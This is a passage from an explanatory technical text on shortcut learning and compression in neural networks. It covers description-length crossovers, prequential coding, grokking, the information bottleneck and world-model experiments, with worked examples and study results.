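Whether 40,000 examples should have been enough depends on what the banded rule costs. Marty and colleagues work this out from the two-part code, in which a message consists of a model and the information needed to correct its predictions. For a rule p and N training examples, the expected length is

total(p) = L(p) + N × E(p) + a part that is the same for every rule

L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule p. E(p) is the average number of extra bits per label that p needs compared with the best possible predictor. The bits that even the best predictor needs come from randomness in the labels. They are the same for every rule, so they do not affect the comparison.

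The cost of the model is fixed, while the excess cost grows in proportion to N. Call the shortcut s and the complex rule c. Setting their totals equal gives the crossover:

N* = (L(c) − L(s)) / (E(s) − E(c))

The shortcut gives the shorter message when there are fewer than N* examples, and the complex rule does when there are more. This holds only if the complex rule is longer and predicts better. If the shortcut predicts the training labels just as well, the denominator is zero and there is no crossover.

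Suppose the shortcut takes 200 bits to describe and costs 0.10 excess bits per label, while the complex rule takes 1,200 bits and costs 0.02. Then

N* = (1,200 − 200) / (0.10 − 0.02) = 12,500

With 5,000 examples, the shortcut's total is 700 bits and the complex rule's is 1,300. With 50,000, the totals are 5,200 and 2,200.

Those differences in excess bits correspond to small differences in accuracy. If there are two classes and the labels contain no errors, a rule that is right about 98.7% of the time needs 0.10 excess bits per label, and one right about 99.8% of the time needs 0.02. The crossover is very sensitive to how often the shortcut fails. If the shortcut needs only 0.03 excess bits, N* rises to 100,000. In the earlier water bird and land bird example, where the shortcut fails much more often, the crossover is about 1,500 photographs. A corresponding threshold applies to agents that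 learn from rewards.

### Measuring the cost of a model with prequential coding

The formula needs a value for L(p), and nobody can read that off a network's weights. Marty and colleagues estimate it with prequential coding, a way of sending labels without ever sending a model. As Yang and colleagues describe it, Alice and Bob agree in advance on the network's design, its starting weights and the training procedure. Alice encodes each label using the predictions of a network trained on the labels she has already sent. Bob has those labels too, so he can train an identical network and decode the next one. By the end he has all the labels, and he can train the final network himself. The total cost is

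L_preq = Σ −log₂ pᵢ₋₁(yᵢ | xᵢ)

where pᵢ₋₁ is the network trained on the first i − 1 examples. Part of this total would remain even if Alice and Bob had started with the final network, p_N. The rest is the estimated cost of the model:

L(p_N) ≈ Σ [−log₂ pᵢ₋₁(yᵢ | xᵢ) + log₂ p_N(yᵢ | xᵢ)]

Retraining after every label would take too long, so the researchers retrain only at intervals that grow exponentially. Suppose, with invented figures, that Alice sends 800 labels in blocks of 100, 100, 200 and 400. She uses an average of 1 bit per label in the first block, then 0.6, 0.3 and 0.15 in the others. The final network would have needed 0.10 throughout, so the excess is 90 + 50 + 40 + 20 = 200 bits, the same as the figure for the shortcut in the example above.

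By this measure, a rule is simple if the network learns it from few examples, so simplicity depends on the learner. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) notes that the code length includes no explicit penalty for complexity but still depends on the learning algorithm.

Every bit that Alice sends encodes a label, so it isn't obvious that this excess measures the description length of a model. Yang and colleagues prove that when a network fits its training labels almost perfectly, the expected excess is at least the description length of its trained parameters, in a code suited to the training procedure. N* requires the difference between two description lengths, but the expected excess is only an upper bound on each, and the difference between two upper bounds can be larger or smaller than the true difference. *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (Elmoznino,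 Marty and Kasetty, 2025) shows that the loss used to train models to predict the next item in a sequence is equivalent to prequential coding.

### Coloured digits

Marty and colleagues tested the crossover on a dataset of handwritten digits in which they could control how complex and how reliable each feature was. The network has to decide whether a digit is at least 5. Each image has three features:

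- The shape of the digit determines the label, although the researchers can flip some of the labels at random to make shape less reliable.
- The colour of the digit, red or green, depends on the label and on which of two environments the image belongs to. In one environment red means "at least 5", and in the other it means "below 5".
- A watermark, a pattern of 32 black or white pixels down the right-hand edge, comes from a bank of patterns that belongs to the environment. It reveals the environment only to a network that has memorised the patterns.

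The test of colour against shape has no watermarks or flipped labels, and three-quarters of the images come from one environment. A rule based on colour is therefore right 75% of the time, which leaves about 0.81 bits of uncertainty per label. A rule based on shape can be right every time but takes more examples to learn.

The test of shape against watermark uses equal numbers of images from the two environments, so colour alone gives no information about the label. The researchers flip 15% of the labels, which limits shape to 85% accuracy and leaves about 0.61 bits of uncertainty per label. They set the colour after flipping the labels, so a network that can identify the environment from the watermark can predict the label exactly from the colour. This requires memorising 100 patterns, 50 for each environment.

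To evaluate each feature separately, the researchers trained networks on data in which they had shuffled all the other features. They estimated how many bits each network takes to describe, using prequential coding, and measured its excess loss on ordinary test images. Because a learner might settle on a rough version of a feature, they also included partly trained networks, which take fewer bits to describe but predict less well. The theory's prediction for each N is the candidate with the smallest total.

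Separately, they trained new networks on the complete images, using training sets of many sizes. They measured how much a network relied on each feature by shuffling that feature among the test images and recording how far accuracy fell. The observed transition is the training set size at which networks start to rely more on one feature than on another.

In both tests, the switch happened approximately where the theory predicted. The researchers then varied how reliable the features were and how many watermark patterns each bank held, from 1 to 100. The network should abandon colour sooner when colour is less reliable, and switch away from shape later when the bank of watermarks is larger. Across all these configurations, the correlation between predicted and observed transitions was 0.976. The predicted values were also close to the observed ones, which a high correlation alone doesn't guarantee,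 since every prediction could be too high by the same factor.

This is good evidence that the trade-off between model bits and excess bits determines when such networks switch. But the theory does not predict from first principles which features will be simple for a network. Its estimates come from training the same kind of network on each feature separately, and it uses them to predict what happens when the features compete. The networks were also small, with two hidden layers of 256 units and no convolutions, because prequential coding requires many training runs.

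The 40,000-example test by Shah and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the formula. Their simple feature is uninformative for 10% of the examples and predicts the rest perfectly, so using it takes 0.1 extra bits per label, or 4,000 bits for the whole training set. A banded feature takes no extra bits for the labels. An ideal two-part compressor would therefore keep the simple feature only if the banded rule took at least 4,000 more bits to describe. Written out by hand, the banded rule would need five extra thresholds, which take far fewer bits than that. It may take many more bits in the network's own code, but Shah and colleagues did not measure how quickly the networks learned it.

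Memorisation is another possible explanation. Shah's networks classified 98% to nearly 100% of their training examples correctly, although the feature they relied on could account for only 95%, so they had memorised many of the exceptions. Each memorised label makes a two-part code longer, but plain gradient descent has no such penalty, so a network can remove most of its remaining loss without learning the better rule. If that is what happened, N* underestimates how much data a network needs whenever it can easily memorise the shortcut's mistakes.

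### Why networks shift gradually

The theory predicts a jump at N*, but the networks moved from one feature to the other over a range of dataset sizes. Marty and colleagues attribute the predicted jump to the fact that each candidate they compared uses only its own set of features. A real network can rely mostly on colour and also use some rough information about shape.

Suppose we add one such hybrid to the earlier example, with a description length of 600 bits and 0.05 excess bits per label. The table gives each rule's total length in bits.

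| Training examples | Shortcut | Hybrid | Complex rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 700 | 850 | 1,300 |
| 12,500 | 1,450 | 1,225 | 1,450 |
| 50,000 | 5,200 | 3,100 | 2,200 |

The hybrid beats the shortcut above 8,000 examples, and the complex rule beats the hybrid only above 20,000. At 12,500 examples, where the first calculation placed the switch from the shortcut to the complex rule, the hybrid beats both. With many hybrids between the two rules, the learner moves from one to the other in a series of small steps.

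This means that a network can be well past the start of the transition and still use the shortcut for some decisions. It also makes real tasks harder to analyse. Marty and colleagues note that most real features are only partly predictive and interact with one another, so there may be no single dominant feature whose replacement marks a crossover.

### When more data makes the rule less reliable

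In the test of shape against watermark, more data eventually did harm. The networks relied more on shape as the training set grew, but then less as they switched to the combination of watermark and colour. That combination predicts the training labels better than shape does, but it fails in a new environment where the watermarks are unfamiliar or the colours have a different meaning.

When the training set is small enough, memorising 100 watermarks takes more bits than it saves, so simplicity bias protects the network from learning them and keeps it using the digit's shape. Marty and colleagues conclude that limiting data can act as regularization, a term for methods that discourage complex solutions.

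The intended rule is therefore best only within a range of dataset sizes. In the worked example, suppose there is also a rule that identifies the environment, takes 5,000 bits to describe and has no excess bits per example. It overtakes the 1,200-bit intended rule at 3,800 / 0.02 = 190,000 examples, so the intended rule is best between 12,500 and 190,000 examples. If the environment rule took only 1,400 bits, it would overtake the shortcut at 12,000 examples, before the intended rule could. The learner would then switch from one unreliable rule to another without ever using the intended one.

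Medical images contain cues much like the watermarks, because hospitals stain and scan tissue samples in different ways that leave traces in the images. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined ten large networks trained on such images. All of them strongly represented which hospital an image came from, and the hospital was easier to predict from their internal representations than the type of tissue or cancer. When classifiers built on these networks mistook one cancer for another, it was typically because the image resembled images of the wrong cancer from the same hospital.

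*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) describes a study by Kömen and colleagues of 20 pathology networks, in which those with more training data tended to be more robust (a correlation of 0.692), though none was fully robust. If these networks behaved like the ones in the watermark test, those trained on the most data might instead be the least robust. However, networks with more training data may also have had images from more hospitals, or better training methods, so the correlation does not isolate the effect of quantity. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) also found no network that was robust on every kind of sample. Hospital cues therefore survive large-scale training, but the clear demonstration that extra data can push a network away from a reliable rule comes from work on coloured digits.

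### More data and more varied data

More data of the same kind raises N but does not change N*. This helps if the shortcut makes mistakes on the training data and N is still below N*. It cannot help in the stars and moons example, where position always gives the correct label. Geirhos and colleagues observed in 2020 that opportunities for shortcuts rarely disappear when a dataset grows, even by orders of magnitude.

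*Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested three control networks trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million recorded robot episodes assembled from many smaller datasets. When instructed to put a spoon on a towel, all three consistently picked up a Coke can instead. The Coke task came from a different dataset in the collection. The networks appear to have matched the scene to a dataset and carried out a task from that dataset, ignoring the instruction.

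A larger dataset can contain a better shortcut than a smaller one. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied the mostly invisible traces that cameras and image processing leave in photographs. JPEG settings are more closely associated with the subject of the picture in ImageNet-21k than in the smaller ImageNet-1k (0.067 against 0.047, on a scale from 0 to 1). Networks trained on ImageNet-21k encoded more information about these traces, and it interfered more with their recognition of objects.

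The training methods for those networks differed slightly, so the researchers also ran a controlled test. They recompressed the images in ImageNet-1k with 22 different JPEG settings and varied how often the images in a class got the setting assigned to that class, while keeping the number of images the same. As the association between class and setting grew stronger, the networks became more sensitive to JPEG settings, and when it was very strong they recognised fewer objects in ordinary photographs. But they did better on test images with the same artificial association, so a test set from the same source would not have revealed the problem.

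More varied data raises the shortcut's excess cost, the denominator of the formula, by adding distinguishing cases, where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. In the worked example, the shortcut fails on about 1.3% of the training examples. If designers collect enough distinguishing cases to raise that to 5%, N* falls from 12,500 to about 3,750.

The variety has to break the link between the shortcut and the label. Xing and colleagues show this for a collection made of two datasets that share no camera viewpoints and no tasks. Within each dataset, viewpoint and task are independent. Across the whole collection, the normalised mutual information between them, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other, is

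4 / (C + 4)

where C adds up the entropy, in bits, of the viewpoints and of the tasks in both datasets. If each dataset has one viewpoint and one task, C is 0 and the viewpoint determines the task. If each has eight equally common viewpoints and eight equally common tasks, C is 12 and the figure drops to 0.25. The viewpoint still identifies the dataset, but that leaves eight possible tasks, or three bits of uncertainty. Overlap between the datasets weakens the link further. So adding another uniform dataset from another laboratory may do little, while filming the same tasks from several shared viewpoints attacks the shortcut directly.

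If collecting new data is impractical, designers can alter the data they have. Stojnić and colleagues found that randomly changing colours, blurring images and converting some to greyscale greatly reduced models' sensitivity to traces left by cameras and image processing. A separate method, applied after training to reduce sensitivity to JPEG settings, also reduced sensitivity to other traces. In earlier work, by contrast, suppressing one shortcut strengthened others.

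Such alterations require designers to know roughly what the shortcut is. They can mask the background behind a cow, but *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that it may not be clear what to mask in a task such as language modelling. Some evidence suggests that training against known shortcuts can help with unknown ones. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 large models on questions about images involving 124 kinds of misleading association, and even the best models often relied on these associations. Further training on synthetic examples improved results on kinds of association that the examples did not cover, but lowered overall performance.

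### Pretraining

A pretrained network has learned from a large, general dataset before it is trained on the task. Marty and colleagues suggest that such a network needs fewer additional bits to describe a complex rule, because it can already extract many of the features the rule uses. If pretraining reduces the complex rule in the worked example from 1,200 bits to 400, N* falls from 12,500 to 2,500.

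The formula also shows how pretraining can fail to help. Pretraining may reduce the number of bits needed to describe the shortcut too, and if it saves the same number of bits for both rules, N* does not change. It may also reduce the bits needed to identify the environment, which lowers the upper threshold beyond which the network abandons the intended rule. The pathology networks, for example, already represent the hospital before anyone trains them to diagnose a particular cancer.

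The experimental results are mixed, which fits this account. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025), feature extractors trained on data without the shortcut made the final layers rely on the intended features. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) tested an image network pretrained on 1.2 million labelled photographs and fine-tuned on pictures of faces. Pretraining helped, but the network still performed much worse than a generative classifier trained from scratch. A generative classifier learns what the images in each class look like, so it has to model much more of an image than the one feature that best separates the classes.

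In an extreme form of pretraining, Shah and colleagues started with a network that already solved the task using banded features, then trained it on data that also contained a perfectly predictive simple feature. The network began to use the simple feature as well. When they instead started from weights halfway between that network and a random one, the trained network relied on the simple feature alone. Learning the complex rule first therefore only partly protects against the shortcut, at least when the simple feature is equally accurate.

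### Training several models

Another approach is to train several networks and combine their answers, which works if the networks make different mistakes. When Shah and colleagues gave networks many equally simple features, networks with different random starts relied on different features, and combining ten networks improved accuracy by about 20%. When one feature was simpler than the rest but right only 75% of the time, every network relied on it, so the combination was also right 75% of the time. The formula gives the same crossover for every network because its terms are the same for all of them.

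*Evading the Simplicity Bias* (Teney et al., 2021) reports that changing a network's random starting weights, design or training settings had no effect on the bias. Teney's later experiments show that the choice of activation function can affect it, but ordinary variation between networks does seem too weak to overcome it. The 2021 paper instead trains a collection of similar models to fit the same data in different ways. On images that combine a digit with a photograph, this produced models that used features the standard networks had ignored.

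This forces some of the models to use rules that an ordinary network would reach only with more data, or never, but it does not lower N*. Designers then have to choose among models that fit the training data about equally well, and they cannot use that data to determine which one follows the intended rule.

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles* (2023) compares two ways of enforcing diversity among models. Requiring models to respond to different parts of an image can work when the shortcut is in the background, but may fail when the shortcut and the intended feature occupy the same place, as colour and shape do in the coloured digits. Requiring models to give different answers avoids this problem, but needs additional images in which the shortcut and the intended feature sometimes indicate different answers. These images don't need labels, but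 designers still have to find or generate them.

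## Which training settings decide how much detail a network keeps?

Penalties on large weights, noise added to the weights, narrow internal codes and the learning rate all affect how much detail a network keeps. These settings limit the total amount, but the loss function and the data largely determine which details it keeps. Stronger compression can therefore help one network replace memorised answers with the intended rule, but cause another to discard information about the object it is supposed to catch.

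These settings act during training and change the resulting network. A distortion tolerance ε can also be used just to measure a trained network. A researcher looks for the shortest description of the network whose loss stays within ε of the original's. A larger ε gives a smaller measured size but doesn't change the network.

### Weight range and precision

DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, give a simple formula for the most information that one positive weight can hold. If the weight can take values up to A in steps of δ, its capacity is

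log₂(A/δ) bits

A weight between 0 and 4 with steps of 1/256 has about 1,024 possible values, so it can hold 10 bits. Halving the range or doubling the step size reduces this to 9 bits.

Weight decay is the most widely used way to limit A. It shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step, so a weight stays large only if the loss gradient keeps pushing it away from zero. This shrinking removes little information, because capacity depends on the logarithm of the range. Confining a weight to a tenth of its former range removes only 3.3 bits. The reduction may be even smaller, because computers store weights as floating-point numbers, which have about the same number of significant digits whether they are large or small.

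Training with noisy weights limits precision instead. At every step the computer adds random noise to a copy of the weights,

θ̃ = θ + δz

where z is drawn from a standard normal distribution. It calculates the output and the gradients with the noisy copy θ̃, then applies the update to the original weights θ. A solution that depends on differences much smaller than δ does badly under this noise, so training moves towards solutions that tolerate imprecision, much like those with a low LLC.

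A coarser number format also limits precision, but the effect on how much a network stores can be small. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-style models on random sequences, which contain no pattern to learn, so a model can beat chance only by memorising them. Capacity averaged 3.83 bits per weight in the 32-bit format float32 and 3.51 in the 16-bit format bfloat16. The two formats cover nearly the same range, but bfloat16 has 16 fewer binary digits of precision, so the formula's upper limit falls by 16 bits per weight. The measured capacity fell by only 0.32. Most of the extra digits were therefore not storing training data, which fits the view of DeMoss and colleagues that much of a network's capacity holds noise from its random start and its training.

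The amount of data also matters, because a network with fixed capacity cannot memorise unlimited data. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models memorised individual passages until their capacity was full. With more text, they memorised less about each passage and learned more general patterns. At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights could hold about 3.6 gigabytes, and the researchers cite a model of that size trained on about 7 terabytes of text. The 3.6-bit figure comes from much smaller models, but the gap is so large that the 8-billion-weight model could not store all its training text word for word.

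### Grokking

In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples, getting them all right while failing on new ones. After many more training steps, its accuracy on new examples rises sharply.

DeMoss and colleagues studied this in small transformers trained on arithmetic modulo 113, in which numbers wrap round to 0 after 112. Each operation was a separate task with about 12,769 possible equations. The researchers trained on 20% of the equations for addition and multiplication and 30% for subtraction and division.

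Their training method combined weight decay and noisy weights with a penalty on the effective rank of each weight matrix. The rank is the number of independent combinations of its inputs that a matrix passes on, so lowering it resembles narrowing a bottleneck. Effective rank also takes into account how strong each combination is. If the strengths, scaled to add up to 1, are σ₁, σ₂ and so on, then

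effective rank = e^H, where H = −Σ σᵢ ln σᵢ

Two equally strong combinations give an effective rank of 2. If one is much weaker than the other, the effective rank is closer to 1.

To measure a network's complexity during training, the researchers coarsened its weights and checked the effect on the loss. They tried different amounts of rounding and rank reduction, and accepted a coarsened version θ̂ only if

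|L(θ) − L(θ̂)| < ε

They then compressed the accepted weights with bzip2, a standard file compressor, and took the smallest file as their estimate. For most results they set ε to 1, which is loose, since guessing uniformly among 113 answers gives a loss of about 4.7. The pattern was similar at other tolerances. Compressing the weights without coarsening them first gave nearly the same size throughout training, because incompressible noise made up most of the file.

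In the regularized networks, complexity rose while the network memorised the training equations and fell as it began to solve new ones. Networks trained without regularization also memorised the equations, but their complexity stayed high and they never generalised. Both kinds of network had the same design and training data, so the training settings must have changed the solution. The comparison cannot separate the effects of the noise and the rank penalty, because the full method used both along with weight decay.

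Networks trained with only weight decay also generalised, but they remained more complex than those trained with the full method. DeMoss and colleagues attribute this to fine detail that small weights can still hold. When they measured complexity by rounding alone, without rank reduction, its rise and fall were not clearly visible in the weight-decay networks for addition and subtraction.

*Grokking as Compression* (Liu, Zhong and Tegmark, 2023) reports a similar fall in a measure that does not use file size. This measure, the linear mapping number, estimates how many different straight-line rules a network applies across its inputs. In three tasks, including addition modulo 31, it fell steadily between memorisation and generalisation. It had a nearly linear relation to the loss on new examples, while the size of the weights had a more complicated one.

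They also give a reason not to measure complexity by weight size. A network without activation functions can compute only one linear mapping, however deep it is, so its linear mapping number is always 1, but its weights can be any size. For example, doubling the weights in one layer and halving those in the next leaves the function unchanged.

A network's size also affects whether it can memorise its training data. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) treats grokking as a competition between the time needed to memorise and the time needed to generalise. Its models stored about 0.785 bits per parameter, plus a constant of about 625 bits. The training set for addition modulo 113 has roughly 2,554 answers of log₂ 113, or about 6.8, bits each, for a total of about 17,400 bits. With that storage capacity, a network would need about 21,000 parameters to memorise them. A smaller network could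 fit all the answers only by using some regularity in them.

### How a lossy model can be the better lossless compressor

In the two-part code, Alice can send Bob coarsened weights instead of the exact weights training produced. Coarsening discards information about the weights, but it can shorten the message Bob needs to recover the training answers exactly.

In a hypothetical example with invented figures, a network trained on addition modulo 113 takes 60,000 bits to write out in full and predicts every training answer with near certainty. Sending the answers without a model would take only 17,400 bits, so the full network doesn't help with compression. A rounded version of the network takes 9,000 bits, and its less certain predictions add 500 bits of corrections. The total is 9,500 bits, and the receiver can still recover every answer.

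More rounding would save further bits on the model but add bits to the corrections. DeMoss and colleagues point out that, by the minimum description length principle, the best tolerance ε is the one that gives the smallest total.

Compression favours the intended rule here because that rule is the only short description of the answers to modular addition. A network that memorises the answers one by one needs bits for each, and those bits don't help it solve new equations. In the earlier bird example, by contrast, the same pressure favoured the background rule when there were few photographs.

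DeMoss and colleagues used each network's compressed size to calculate a theoretical limit on its error on new examples, but the networks were still too complex for the limit to be informative. Their results link changes in complexity to generalisation, but a network's compressed size alone did not guarantee that it would generalise.

### Small weights and short descriptions

In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) directly compared small weights with short descriptions. They started with small recurrent networks (which read a sequence one symbol at a time) that already solved their tasks perfectly, then continued the search under different penalties to see whether it would keep the perfect solution.

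The L1 penalty adds up the absolute values of the weights, and the L2 penalty adds up their squares, much as weight decay does. The description-length penalty counts the bits needed to write down the network, with each weight written as a fraction. A weight of 0.1 takes few bits because it equals 1/10, while 0.02234 takes more because it equals 1,117/50,000. L1 and L2 penalise 0.1 more heavily because it is larger, although it contains less information.

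The networks had to predict the next symbol in strings from artificial languages. One language consisted of correctly matched parentheses, another added square brackets, and a third was a fragment of English with sentences such as "dogs think that dogs sleep". The search used a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to many networks and keeps the ones that score best. The table gives each final network's description length and how far its test loss exceeded the best possible value.

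| Penalty | Parentheses | Parentheses and brackets | Toy English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect starting network | 113 bits, 0.0% | 579 bits, 0.0% | 870 bits, 0.0% |
| Description length | 113 bits, 0.1% | 327 bits, 2.0% | 414 bits, 2.0% |
| L1 | 753 bits, 7.5% | 1,629 bits, 16.1% | 1,215 bits, 12.6% |
| L2 | 1,140 bits, 10.7% | 2,248 bits, 21.3% | 1,330 bits, 21.0% |
| None, with a size limit | 353 bits, 15.1% | 1,757 bits, 12.5% | 2,625 bits, 39.4% |

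L1 and L2 led the search away from perfect solutions and towards larger networks that fitted accidental patterns in the training strings. The size of the gaps is less certain than their direction. Many of the networks gave zero probability to symbols that did occur, which makes the loss infinite, so the researchers replaced those zeros with a tiny number. The gaps were also much smaller when the search could change only the weights, not the design, at 1.1% with L1 and 1.2% with L2 on the parentheses task.

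The description-length penalty did not always preserve the perfect solution either. For parentheses and brackets, the starting network and its training data took 2,701 bits in total. The search found a shorter network that reduced the total to 2,457 bits but predicted both the training and test strings slightly less well. The lower total counted as an improvement, even though the search had replaced the correct rule with a simpler approximation.

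Gradient descent cannot use a description-length penalty, because the length of a fraction changes in jumps and has no slope to follow. When Abudy and colleagues trained perfect networks by gradient descent with L1, L2 or no penalty, the networks' performance on the test strings got worse. Noisy weights and rank penalties work with gradient descent, but they only approximate a description-length penalty.

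### Bottleneck width and small objects

A bottleneck limits the representation of each input instead of the weights. If a network must encode a frame as 32 symbols, each with 32 possible values, the code can carry at most 160 bits. The position of the sixteen-pixel ball from the earlier example takes about 12 bits, so it would fit. Whether the network includes it depends on how much it lowers the loss compared with other details that could use the same bits.

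Capacity matters, as the two versions of *Drama* showed. But experiments with the Dreamer family of agents, which learn to act inside a world model, show that changing the loss can matter a great deal too. The original Dreamer trains its world model to redraw each frame from a compact code. Okada and Taniguchi (2020) found in *Dreaming* that small or thin objects often disappeared from the redrawn frames or appeared in the wrong place, which they called "object vanishing".

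They replaced the redrawing task with a contrastive one, in which the network has to match a code to the right frame among many. A detail is useful in this task if it helps tell frames apart, even if it covers few pixels. They left the rest of the agent largely unchanged. The table gives average scores, out of 1,000, on simulated control tasks.

| Task | Dreamer, with redrawing | Dreaming, without redrawing |
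|---|---|---|
| Reach a small target | 8 | 868 |
| Reach a large target | 947 | 905 |
| Catch a ball in a cup | 698 | 925 |
| Make a two-legged walker walk | 955 | 469 |
| Make a cheetah-like robot run | 781 | 566 |

The two methods did about equally well with a large target, but the original Dreamer almost never succeeded with a small one. Scores varied widely between runs, but the difference on the small target is far too large for that variation to explain.

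Removing the redrawing task was not enough by itself. A simpler contrastive version of Dreamer scored only 115 on the small target, and Dreaming scored 11 when Okada and Taniguchi trained it without random cropping of the images.

The new loss kept the small target, but in the walking and running tasks it had the opposite problem of dropping a large background that mattered. The camera follows the robot, so the moving floor pattern is the main sign of its speed. The researchers suggest that the contrastive network could tell frames apart by the robot's posture alone, so training did little to make it represent the floor. In the running task, the floor pattern did vanish from frames redrawn from the network's codes.

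Morihira, Nahar and colleagues (2026), in *R2-Dreamer*, tested agents on five control tasks after shrinking the important objects to a few pixels. For instance, they reduced a ball to a twelfth of its original size and a pole to a twentieth of its width. Their own agent trains its codes to predict features of the image, while keeping those features from duplicating one another, instead of redrawing frames. It did substantially better on these tasks than DreamerV3, a later version of Dreamer, which was competitive with it on the ordinary tasks.

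Randomly shifting the training images made the new agent worse on the tiny objects, although random cropping had been essential to Dreaming. Morihira and colleagues suggest that such changes can distort a detail only a few pixels across. Altering images to help one network ignore irrelevant detail can therefore remove information that another network needs.

Other designs specify which parts of the image matter. *Make the Pertinent Salient* (2024) uses masks that mark the objects involved in the task. These masks are easy to obtain in a simulation, but designers have to know in advance which objects to mark. *TaskSense* (Islam and Huber, 2026) has the network learn a mask instead. The network reconstructs only the selected regions, is penalized for selecting too much, and has to predict the agent's action from the change between two frames. The agent matched DreamerV3 on standard tasks and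 outperformed it when the images contained visual distractions.

Predicting the agent's own actions favours details related to those actions. Something that moves independently, such as a pedestrian, may contribute little to the prediction if the agent has not yet learned to respond to it. A learned mask therefore replaces the bias towards large objects with a different bias, which may not suit the task.

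Newer world models can keep much more relevant detail. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) reports that Dreamer 4 accurately predicts how objects interact in the video game Minecraft, which earlier world models could not do. An agent trained inside this world model, using only recorded play, learned to obtain diamonds, which takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Dreamer 4 differs from its predecessors in both network design and training objective, so this result does not isolate the effect of a wider bottleneck.

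### The trade-off parameter β

The information bottleneck puts a price on detail instead of fixing the size of the code. Its objective is the one given earlier, where a representation Z of an input X is used to predict a target Y:

I(X; Z) − β I(Y; Z)

As β approaches 0, only the penalty for keeping information matters, and the best representation maps every input to the same point. As β grows without limit, the best representation keeps everything in the input that helps predict the target, though it can still discard the rest.

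If a detail takes r extra bits and adds s bits of information about the target, keeping it lowers the objective when β is greater than r/s. Because s can't be greater than r, keeping a detail can't lower the objective unless β is greater than 1. If the ball's position takes 12 bits and adds half a bit about the target, β has to be above 24.

Compressing a network's representation can favour a different rule from compressing its weights. In the bird photographs, the background is right 90% of the time, so one bit that records it gives about 0.53 bits of information about the label. One bit that records the kind of bird gives a full bit. Whenever β is above 1, the objective therefore favours the kind of bird over the background. It penalises the bits in the representation but not the bits needed to describe how the network recognises beaks, feathers and feet. A penalty on description length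 includes those bits too and may favour the background.

### Compression during language-model pretraining

Developers of language models don't normally set β, since the usual loss only rewards predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Conklin and colleagues use the information bottleneck to measure how this training affects a model's representations. They followed three OLMo2 models with 1, 7 and 32 billion parameters through pretraining, using 10,000 samples of text from the web.

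They could not calculate the exact information in such large representations, so they estimated it. They scaled each representation to the same length, compared its direction with 100 random directions, and turned the similarities into probabilities. The average of these probabilities over many tokens shows how widely the representations are spread. If representations of the same token are much less spread out than representations in general, they carry a lot of information about that token.

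The full preceding text is almost always unique, so the researchers used the current token, or a sequence of two to four tokens, to stand for the input. They did the same for the text that follows. Their "optimality" score is I(Y; Z) / I(X; Z), which approaches 1 when nearly all the information kept about the input also helps predict what comes next.

The largest model expanded its representations and then compressed them, as the 7-billion-parameter model did. The smallest expanded too, but then fluctuated and drifted away from the limit. Size was not the only factor. The Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters compressed late in training, while the one with 6.9 billion was still expanding. Conklin and colleagues suggest that the larger Pythia model had not trained for long enough. Pythia models trained on about 300 billion tokens, compared with 4 trillion for the smallest OLMo2 model. SmolLM2,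 with 1.7 billion parameters and 11 trillion training tokens, behaved much like the smallest OLMo2 model.

These results bear on an older dispute about whether compression helps networks generalise. In 2015 Tishby and Zaslavsky predicted that networks would first fit their targets and then compress their inputs, which would help them generalise. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported both phases in small networks in 2017. In 2019 Saxe and colleagues showed that the compression phase could depend on the activation function, and Goldfeld and colleagues found that networks could generalise without a compression phase. The OLMo2 results show that both phases can also occur in large language models, though the exceptions suggest that the phases depend on model size and the amount of training data. The results do not establish that generalisation requires compression.

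Conklin and colleagues also compared the information kept by 47 finished models with the models' average scores on six benchmarks. Models that kept less information about individual tokens tended to do better (a correlation of −0.38). The amount of information about the text that follows was almost unrelated to performance by itself (0.08), but the optimality score was correlated with performance (0.52). Performance correlated most strongly (0.76) with the amount of information in the representations about which of two answers human raters preferred. This preference information also correlated with how well models followed precise instructions (0.39), while optimality was almost unrelated to it (0.07).

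Models from the same family share data and training methods, so these are not 47 independent tests. The estimates also depend on the text sample and don't account for the length of each representation. They are better for comparing models than for finding the true number of bits in any one model.

Even a perfect measurement of how much detail a model keeps would not identify the objective it has learned. Suppose the background matches the type of bird in every training photograph, and half of the photographs show water birds. A representation of the background and a representation of the bird each keep one bit about the image and provide one bit about the label. They score the same on these photographs but give opposite answers for a duck on a lawn. To tell them apart, researchers need to test a case like the duck or find out what the bit represents.

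### Learning rate and batch size

The learning rate, η in gradient descent, can change how compressible a network is and which features it uses, even though it does not explicitly limit the weights or the representation. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers on data with a simple misleading feature and a more complex reliable one. In one dataset, the colour of a handwritten digit matched its label in 97.5% of training images but was unreliable in the test set.

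Networks trained with higher learning rates relied more on the reliable feature and kept more of their accuracy when the researchers removed some of their units. On coloured digits, the gap in test accuracy between the best and worst learning rates was about 4 percentage points for a simple network, 23 for ResNet18 and 31 for the larger ResNet50. Across all the datasets, the largest gap was about 50 points.

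The more compressible networks thus depended less on the shortcut, which suggests that not every form of compression favours shortcuts. Barsbey and colleagues propose an explanation based on training errors. Networks usually learn the simple feature first. A high learning rate then makes the weights and outputs grow quickly, so the network becomes very confident in the shortcut, even on the few training images where the shortcut is wrong. Those images come to dominate the loss.

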